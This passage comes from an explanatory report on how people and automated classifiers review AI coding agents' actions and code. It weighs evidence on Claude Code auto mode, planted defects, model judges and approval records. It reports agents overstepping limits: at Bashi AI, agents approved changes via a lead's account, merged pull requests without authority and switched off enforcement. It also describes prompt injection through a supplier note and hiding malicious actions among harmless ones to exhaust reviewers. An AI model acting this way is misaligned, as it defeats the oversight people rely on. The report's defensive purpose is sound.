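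The slower check also keeps auto mode from handing control back too soon in long sessions, which would bring back the prompts it was meant to remove. With the fast filter alone, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 with both checks.

The 83% catch rate rests on only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 70% to 91%. The cases also came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

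### Mistaking earlier consent for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's shared history. Approving one action also doesn't mean that the user would approve a similar one later. Some of the code reviewers discussed earlier failed in much the same way, by naming a defect and then approving the code.

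Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost. Its current documentation requires a user who wants to clear a blocked action to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. The approval then covers only that action unless the user says otherwise. The August announcement gives no new catch rate for real cases of overstepping, so it is unclear whether the classifier now makes this mistake less often.

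In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 prompts that invite this kind of error. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left the target, the extent of the change or the risk vague. Agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode caught only 19% of those that went too far.

Part of the problem was that the classifier didn't review every action. Auto mode allows edits to project files without a check. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions, and agents often used them to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of the bad ones and 31.9% of the good ones, so a block was no sign that an action was bad.

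Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workloads, and don't see a contradiction. Ordinary sessions contain far fewer ambiguous requests. Still, vague requests are where users most need an approver who will stop and ask what they meant.

### Independent tests and what a command conceals

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested auto mode in October on 682 tasks in which an agent could easily cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval. However, the agent safely finished 44.0% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 57.4% without approval, partly because it more often declined or stopped to ask the user.

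This comparison is a rough guide to the product Anthropic ships. The agent was the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, the classifier was a small OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's default, and the runs without approval used different agent software. Wu and colleagues were also testing a competing system of their own.

Their explanation for the misses applies to any model that does the checking. The same build command can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, and a reader can't tell which from its text. The permission prompts that Zhong and colleagues studied had the same problem. A model that reads only the command's text may be no better at predicting its effect than the person it replaced.

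Anthropic also commissioned outside tests and reports that none of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode succeeded. But even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Against an OpenAI model, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's reviewer agent, down from 19.03% without it. This is better evidence that an automated check can help, though OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

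Commissioned tests are more informative than a vendor's own, but Anthropic still chose what to commission and publish. In a blog post on the new default, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but asks for more independent confirmation. He also prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious damage, which would limit the harm from any miss.

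Many of the agents that auto mode supervises are Claude models, and so is its default classifier. Models can favour text written by models from their own family, which could make the classifier lenient, although removing the agent's explanations leaves less of that text for it to favour. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with an equally capable classifier from another developer, so nobody outside the company can tell how much this matters.

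### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a production database.

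Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity it tested. This comparison is more realistic than the experiment with paid testers because people were doing their own work and had something to lose.

However, the share of flagged sessions that contain serious harm doesn't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and six in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

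The users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. Some developers may have left manual approval on because their work was riskier. They may also have had allow rules that let harmful commands run without a prompt, in which case no tired person approved them.

Session length could bias the comparison against auto mode instead. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. If auto-mode sessions contain more actions, the same rate of harm per session would mean less harm per action. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevented.

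### When the check hands the decision back

An automated check can also recognise a problem and ask a person what to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

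Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask first or could never act.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
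|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated reviewer referred all seven excess actions to participants, who then approved 46.1% of them. It also referred three of the 11 actions that the task required. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the excess actions, but also those three required ones.

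Fatigue is unlikely to explain these approvals, since the study took about 11 minutes. The harm was imaginary, and participants may have found some of the extra actions useful. Most approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but posed little danger. The approval rates are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a command that deletes a database.

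User-written rules did worst because participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and most of the excess actions that went ahead did so because someone approved them when asked. After adjustment for differences between the actions, the rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excess actions than having participants review each action. They blocked 14.5 points fewer than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the pattern was similar among the original participants. All three groups felt equally in control.

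Auto mode avoids some of this weakness because it reports a blocked action to the agent instead of the user. But users can also approve blocked actions from a list, and after repeated blocks Claude Code starts prompting them for approval again. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. A user in the habit of approving prompts could therefore allow an action just after the classifier has blocked the agent several times. Anthropic hasn't reported how often users approve actions when these prompts return.

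### Who signs off on code

Code review raises the same question about who has the final say. In March, Anthropic launched an automated reviewer that looks for bugs in pull requests and ranks them by severity. The company said that approval was "still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*.

In every review, GitHub Copilot states whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub says this assessment doesn't count as an approval by itself, but if an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can give one that counts towards the required number. Repository administrators can limit this to certain files, such as documentation, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. GitHub announced the feature in September as a public preview.

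In a repository that requires only one approval, Copilot could therefore satisfy the rule without a person reading the code. GitHub (2026) had announced a few days earlier that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. In announcing Copilot approvals, GitHub didn't say whether they also count for code written by that agent.

Anthropic warns that counting approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count one from a bot. It advises assigning people as owners of every part of the codebase, requiring an owner's approval, and keeping owners' credentials away from agents. That last precaution would have prevented agent sessions at Bashi AI from approving changes through the technical lead's account. By default, auto mode also blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

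*The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, Anthropic's guide to software development with agents, argues that line-by-line review can't keep up and reserves human review for regulated and critical code. For that code, agents first check the change for bugs, security problems and departures from the written plan. A person, who isn't expected to read every line, then judges whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

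In one of Anthropic's examples, an insurance website requests a customer's claim status every time it redraws a panel. The code could look fine to someone reading only the changed lines. An agent that also reads the plan can see that the older system behind the website accepts only 50 requests a second, and that the panel was supposed to store the status.

People may be better at judging intent than commands, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. However, the code that carries out a sound plan can still contain a serious defect. If the agents miss it, a person who reviews only the intent and the agents' findings will probably miss it too.

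According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), the team now looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. Both measures are sensible, but they count only problems that someone has discovered and, like the rate of defects after merging, can hide a falling catch rate.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the codebase, and that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. O'Reilly had earlier reported that Anthropic still expected its engineers to understand every line their agents wrote, at least for now. An engineer can understand one change without knowing the whole system, but the less anyone knows about the system, the harder it is to judge what a change might break.

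### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Some customers in Vorwerck's account already work this way. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews comments on colleagues' code before Claude sends them. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

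Occasional review by hand may work better than constant prompting. Someone who has just switched to manual approval for a risky job expects trouble and has not already clicked through 50 harmless requests. But nobody has measured how often developers who work this way catch problems, and long stretches of automatic approval could leave them out of practice. They also have to recognise in advance that a job is risky, and agents sometimes cause serious damage during tasks that looked routine at the start.

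## Designs that keep a rejection informative

A rejection quota can stop reviewers from approving everything, but it doesn't ensure that they reject the bad changes. If 30 of 1,000 changes are bad and reviewers must reject at least 10%, even a perfect reviewer has to reject 70 good changes. A reviewer who meets the quota by rejecting 100 changes at random stops only three bad ones on average. A 3% quota would match the share of bad changes, but Gates A and B in the earlier example would both meet it despite their very different catch rates.

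A quota mostly changes how much evidence reviewers require before they object. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the opposite shift, in which people searching X-ray images find a smaller share of threats and raise fewer false alarms when threats become rarer. Pressure to reject more would tend to increase both detections and false alarms, as Jin and Chen's longest prompt did with GPT-4o.

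A rejection is informative when bad work is much more likely to receive one than good work. Several designs aim to widen that gap, or at least measure it. In the table, "partly tested" means the evidence is indirect, incomplete or inconclusive, and "proposed" means nobody has measured the effect on real reviewers.

| Design | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects | Partly tested | Long use at airports, one experiment with permission prompts |
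| Correction for a lenient judge | Tested | One task, feedback on student code |
| Minority veto | Tested | The same task |
| Approving plans instead of single actions | Partly tested | Users reject more plans, but the catch rate is unknown |
| Limiting how much reaches a reviewer | Proposed | A simulation |
| Showing an action's consequences | Partly tested | One experiment with 80 people |
| Reviewing in a fresh context | Partly tested | Conflicting experiments |
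| Running tests and proposed fixes | Tested | Short benchmark programs |
| Separate identities for agents | Proposed | Recommended after problems at one company |
| Approvals tied to an exact version | Partly tested | Use at one company, with no measure of defects |
| Reviewer rotation and audits of approval runs | Proposed | None |

### Choosing, inserting and withdrawing planted defects

A planted defect is a known-bad item that a team inserts into the review queue to measure the catch rate. Because the team already knows the right verdict, it can detect a miss without waiting for the defect to cause trouble. But a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted defect, so the team also needs to measure the false rejection rate. It can do this by inserting known-good items or having a second engineer check a sample of rejections.

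Planted faults should resemble the failures that the gate exists to stop. A team can start with changes it later had to undo and commands that caused incidents, then recreate the same faults in current work. Someone outside the review rota should confirm that each one really is a fault. The team should include rare kinds of fault, because people miss those most often, and report the results for them separately if there are enough of them.

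Planted test items should arrive by the same route as ordinary work, at random points in the day or session. Random timing would also help show whether the catch rate falls as a session goes on, a question left unresolved in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

A plant in a permission prompt is easy to withdraw safely because the team can change the displayed text and nothing else, as Anthropic did. A planted pull request is riskier because it may merge automatically once approved. The merge system should therefore block every plant, even if reviewers approve it, using a list that neither the reviewers nor the agents can read. If the team added the fault to a genuine change, someone must then review that change without the fault. The team should also remove plants from any record that other agents read, since agents in Vaid's experiments copied even cheats labelled "rejected".

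Reviewer agents are easier to test, because a team can run them thousands of times on copies of past work outside the live pipeline. The copies need to preserve the conversation in which the reviewer would normally see the work. They should also include mistakes the writing agent made, because a model may judge its own mistakes more leniently than another model's.

### What airports learned from false threats

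Airports have long tested their security staff in this way. In threat image projection, a system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the system put it there. If it did, the screener examines the X-ray again with the false threat removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

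*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million of these false threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system was set to place one in about 3% of bags. The researchers asked how many false threats are needed to compare screeners fairly, and whether their scores on these images predict who will find real prohibited items.

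Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or comparing groups. Scores that affect someone's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324 false threats per screener in six months, depending on the period. The number rose as the average score approached 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when that happens.

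To check the scores against real threats, they used nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for false threats, so the scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

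One reason is that some false threats look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. A threat might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would leave it. The share judged unrealistic was 8% for images with a threat inside a bag and 65% for those with a threat among loose items in a tray.

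Screeners who learn to spot these oddities can score well and still miss real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest placing more, but not all, of the false threats inside bags, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays. Another option is to prepare complete images in advance and discard the unrealistic ones, but this works only where screeners can't see the actual bag.

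In code review, a planted change could stand out because it comes from an unfamiliar account or breaks something unrelated to the task. It would probably be harder to recognise if the usual agent wrote the whole pull request with the fault included than if somebody added the fault to a genuine pull request afterwards. Before using a set of planted changes, a team could mix them with real ones and ask a few engineers to pick them out. If the engineers can do so without finding the faults, the measured catch rate will be too high.

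Telling reviewers whether a change was planted can also mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no false threat. A code reviewer who objects to a genuine change could likewise assume it is safe after hearing that it wasn't a plant, so the objection should still be investigated as usual.

The evidence that planted test cases improve attention is weaker than the evidence that they measure it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the catch rate, but they also raised false alarms. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the benefit of such a burst carried over when threats became rare again. But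 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve the catch rate over having each case screened twice.

### How much fifty plants can reveal

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 plants. The estimated catch rate is 90%, but another 50 plants would probably give a slightly different figure. For a proportion *p* from *n* plants, a standard 95% interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

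If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted defects, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so it would be just as narrow if every planted defect were unrealistically easy to catch.

Fifty plants are enough to show that a gate has stopped working, but too few to detect a modest decline. If the same team later caught 40 of another 50, the drop from 90% to 80% could easily be chance. A drop to 30 of 50 would be hard to explain by chance.

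A catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many bad changes passed. If the same reviewers rejected 36 real bad changes over the period, a catch rate of 90% implies that 40 arrived and four passed. The ends of the interval give about two and ten. This assumes that real defects are as easy to find as planted ones.

Plants take up reviewers' time, and a small team collects results slowly. A team that reviews 25 changes a day and adds one plant every two days needs 20 working weeks to reach 50 plants. At 30 minutes a review, reviewing the plants takes 25 hours. Most teams will therefore be able to measure the gate as a whole but not each reviewer. In Yu and colleagues' study of repeat reviewers, the median reviewer had only 17 reviews of agents' code, too few to include even one plant at the rate airports use.

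### Correcting for a lenient judge

Once a team knows how often a model judge errs, it can correct the judge's overall approval rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for a gate's approval rate, which Jain and colleagues also use, gives the share of good work, *g*, where *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate:

*g* = [observed approval rate − (1 − *c*)] / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose a judge approves 96% of good items and 75% of bad ones, so its catch rate is 25% and its false rejection rate is 4%. If it approves 92% of an agent's work, the estimated share of good work is (0.92 − 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.04), or about 81%. A team that assumed every verdict was correct would think that 8% of the work was bad, when the figure is about 19%. About 16% of the approved items would be bad.

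The correction magnifies small errors because it divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Here that difference is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the observed approval rate moves the estimate by about five points. With 1,000 judged items, chance can shift the observed rate by 1.7 points either way, which moves the estimate by eight. For a judge that caught 90% of bad items and rejected 4% of good ones, a one-point error would move the estimate by 1.2 points.

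Errors in the catch rate also affect the estimate. The estimated share of good work is 75% if the judge catches 20% of bad items and 85% if it catches 30%. Measuring a 25% catch rate to within five percentage points takes nearly 300 known-bad items. If the judge approves more than 96% of the work, the formula gives an impossible share above 100%, which may mean that the judge treats this agent's work differently from the work the team tested it on.

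Jain and colleagues extended the idea to many judges at once. Each of their 14 models wrote feedback on student programs, and each judged the feedback from all 14, which produced a table of 196 approval rates. They searched for the 42 numbers that best fit the table: the share of each model's feedback that was good, and two error rates for each judge. The table alone isn't enough to determine these numbers, because a high approval rate could come from good feedback or a lenient judge. Human labels for some of the models' feedback provide the information needed to distinguish the two.

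The researchers assessed each method by its largest error in estimating the share of a model's feedback that was valid.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Least accurate single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with human labels for five models | 1.2 |

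With human labels for just one model, the regression roughly matched the veto. The figure of 1.2 is probably a little generous. Calibrating on five of the six labelled models left only one for testing each time, so 1.2 is the average of six separate errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six. Labelling five models took about 200 hours of expert work, though a team could reuse the labels to assess later models.

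The method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the work, which isn't true of judges that favour output from their own model family. The correction also applies only to the total, so a team can use it to learn that about a fifth of an agent's work is bad, but not which items to reject.

### Giving a minority a veto

Judges can vote on each item, but a majority vote is too lenient when most of the judges lean towards approval. Jain and colleagues therefore let any four of the 14 judges block an item. This rule had a catch rate of 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and a false rejection rate of 4.5%.

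That is an improvement, but it would still make a poor gate. Of 1,000 items with 30 bad ones, the veto would stop about nine bad items and 44 good ones, and each item would need 14 reviews. Lowering the threshold to a single judge's veto can't solve the problem. It would catch at most 74% of invalid feedback, because about 26% got past all 14 judges, and it could reject up to 42% of valid feedback, because all 14 accepted only about 58%.

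Missing verdicts also affect how a team should set up a vote. In the original data, 9.7% of verdicts were missing, usually because a judge didn't return its answer in the required format. A rule that requires a certain number of approvals treats missing verdicts as objections, while a veto counts only actual rejections. The veto worked almost equally well on the original and repaired data. A team still needs some human labels to choose the threshold, since four may be the wrong number for another task or set of judges.

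### Asking about fewer, larger decisions

Human attention is scarcer than model verdicts, so it can be more useful to improve the questions that people are asked. One option is to have them review whole plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

The gap doesn't prove that people catch more errors in plans. Many users probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach or have thought of something to add, and Anthropic doesn't report their reasons. Plan approval is therefore only partly tested. A fuller test would plant faults in plans, such as a step that deletes an old database table before copying its contents, and count how often users notice them.

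A good plan also doesn't guarantee good actions, so a team that drops most prompts needs other limits on what the agent can do. Those limits tend to loosen. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" click permanently widens an agent's permissions, and as of April 2026 they had found no production system with a principled way to both widen and narrow them. A permission that expired at the end of a task would replace many small decisions with one, and the agent couldn't still use it months later.

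### Treating oversight as a limited supply

If people get worse at reviewing with every request, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulated reviewer and 125 agent actions that Turan labelled by hand. A guard gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to the reviewer, and lets the rest go ahead without review.

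The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches a set capacity. After that, each request lowers its reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the minimum after 65 requests. Raising the guard's threshold lets more dangerous actions through unreviewed but keeps the reviewer more reliable on the actions it does review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is reviewed |
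|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan presents this as a modelling result, and the best level falls below 100% largely because Turan assumed that reviewers tire. The percentages also aren't targets for a real team, because two thirds of the actions in the model were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and the reviewer started out perfect. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so saving their attention for fewer prompts might help much less than in the model.

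The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time with either guard.

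A team that limits how many reviews each person does in a day must also decide what happens to the remaining requests. Approving them automatically would give an attacker an easy way in. Holding them for another reviewer or the next day is safer, but it brings back the delays that encourage quick approval.

### Showing what an action would do

Some requests look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a normal prompt doesn't reveal that the user has forbidden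 sending this data.

In November 2026, the researchers reported an experiment with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. One group saw a short description of the action, and another saw its exact details. A third group also saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, along with a sentence stating the action's combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This sentence linked to the steps that supported it and didn't say whether the action broke the rules.

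| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence added about eight percentage points to the catch rate compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from about 20 points better to four points worse. The consequence display saved about five seconds per decision, but it didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where each group approved 7 of 30.

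Reviewers who saw the consequence display caught more unsafe actions but also rejected more safe ones. If these rates held for 1,000 requests with 30 unsafe ones, using it instead of the short description would stop about nine more unsafe actions and block about 57 more safe ones. Reviewers would also spend nearly five more hours reading in total. That could be worthwhile before an agent sends confidential data, but not before every command. The rates would probably also be worse in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare and reviewers stop expecting them.

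The display depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from, using the agent's recorded actions rather than its own account of them. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations. When it automatically blocked flagged and uncertain actions, the number of malicious runs in which one agent caused harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100.

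If the software misses a violation, its reassuring summary could make the reviewer more likely to approve. Hossain and colleagues haven't tested whether people notice a wrong summary. They also recommend tying approval to the exact action on the screen and checking again if any detail changes, so that an agent can't get approval for one file and send another.

### Evidence from outside the change

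A reviewer who sees only a change and the author's explanation has to judge whether the change sounds right. Reviewing in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the change, can remove one source of bias, but it doesn't give the reviewer anything new to check.

Running the code provides new evidence. The two engineers who worked with Manji at Bashi AI both said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine even though the automated checks had passed. We can't tell from two people's recollections how often this happens, but they suggest why an approver who only rereads what the agent wrote adds little.

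Jin and Chen used the same principle to check a model's rejections. They tested each rejected program alongside the model's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix didn't improve on it. If both versions failed, Jin and Chen fell back on the benchmark's own tests, showed the model the failed tests, and let it judge again up to twice.

On HumanEval, the method cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate from 46.0% to 8.7%, while its catch rate fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. With 970 good programs and 30 bad ones, it would prevent about 360 false rejections and approve an average of about 0.36 more bad programs.

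The method can only overturn rejections, so it can't correct a reviewer that approves too much. It also depends on good tests. On QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow, four of the five models approved a slightly larger number of buggy programs with the method than without it. In a real project, a reviewer may be right to reject a program that passes every test, because it has a problem that no test covers, such as a security hole.

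Jin and Chen also propose that a reviewer should cite the requirement the code violates and give an input that makes the code fail. They haven't tested this rule, but it would let a pipeline check many objections automatically. A similar rule for approvals could require the reviewer to list the tests it ran and what they covered, which would expose a verifier that only checked whether the code compiled.

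### Recording who approved which version

Even good evidence is of little use if nobody can tell who assessed it. At Bashi AI, agents gave approvals through the technical lead's account, and Manji recommends giving each agent its own identity to prevent this from happening again.

Separate accounts aren't enough, because the GitHub permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. Like Anthropic, Manji would also require approval from a code owner and name only people as owners. Agents could still comment and merge, but only people could change the rule. An agent's note that a person agreed would prove nothing, so the person's decision has to come through a channel the agent can't use.

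Written instructions are a weak substitute for these restrictions. In August, an agent at Bashi AI that was supposed only to do research merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, and 35 of them existed only as text. Based on this experience, Manji recommends separate identities but doesn't report how the gate performed with them.

More evidence is available on tying approval to the exact version reviewed. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled outdated approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests in the last three weeks of the study, and reviewers approved 83 of those again before the merge.

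However, the protection applied only to the main and production branches. On 14 October an agent merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the stack, so six of the seven were merged with an approval for an older version and before any test had started. When the combined change reached the main branch, GitHub cancelled the earlier approval and an engineer had to approve the new version.

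Manji also wrote a check that doesn't rely on GitHub to enforce the rule. For each merged pull request, it asks two questions:

- Did someone other than the author approve the final version before the merge, without later withdrawing that approval?
- Did the latest required test on that version start, finish and pass before the merge?

Checking all 786 pull requests took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run the check on a schedule. The check found merges made while agents had switched enforcement off, and others that a script had wrongly recorded as passing. It can't show whether anyone read the code. Cancelling approvals too readily may encourage people to stop reading, because they have to approve unchanged work again. A team could reduce this risk by asking for a new approval only when the proposed change itself is different.

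### Rotating reviewers and auditing long runs

Yu and colleagues propose three ways to keep reviewers from approving code automatically, but they tested none of them. A team could rotate reviewers so that no one handles too much agent code, audit long runs of approvals, or show reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later.

Rotation should help most if reviewers lose interest through repetition, but switching them to a different agent may not be enough. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rates rose by nine to ten percentage points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. The comparison is small, but it suggests that the habit of approving carries over between agents, so reviewers may need a break from agent code altogether. Rotation also brings in reviewers who know less about the code and may miss faults that a regular reviewer would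 recognise.

People who see their own approval rates could start treating them as an informal quota. A reviewer who sees that colleagues reject more might object to good work, especially if a manager can see the figures too. The share of planted defects that each reviewer catches would be a better measure to share, once enough defects have been planted for it to be meaningful.

A long run of approvals is worth auditing, but it isn't evidence of carelessness. If 3% of changes are bad, a perfect reviewer still has a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row. The audit has to examine the approved changes, and it needs a large sample. At the same 3% rate, a gate that catches half the bad changes leaves about 1.5% of approved changes bad. An auditor who checks 100 of them has a 22% chance of finding nothing wrong, so a clean result wouldn't rule out such a gate. By contrast, with 50 planted defects,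 a gate that catches half would stop about 25, and one that catches 90% would stop about 45. An audit can, however, find kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant.
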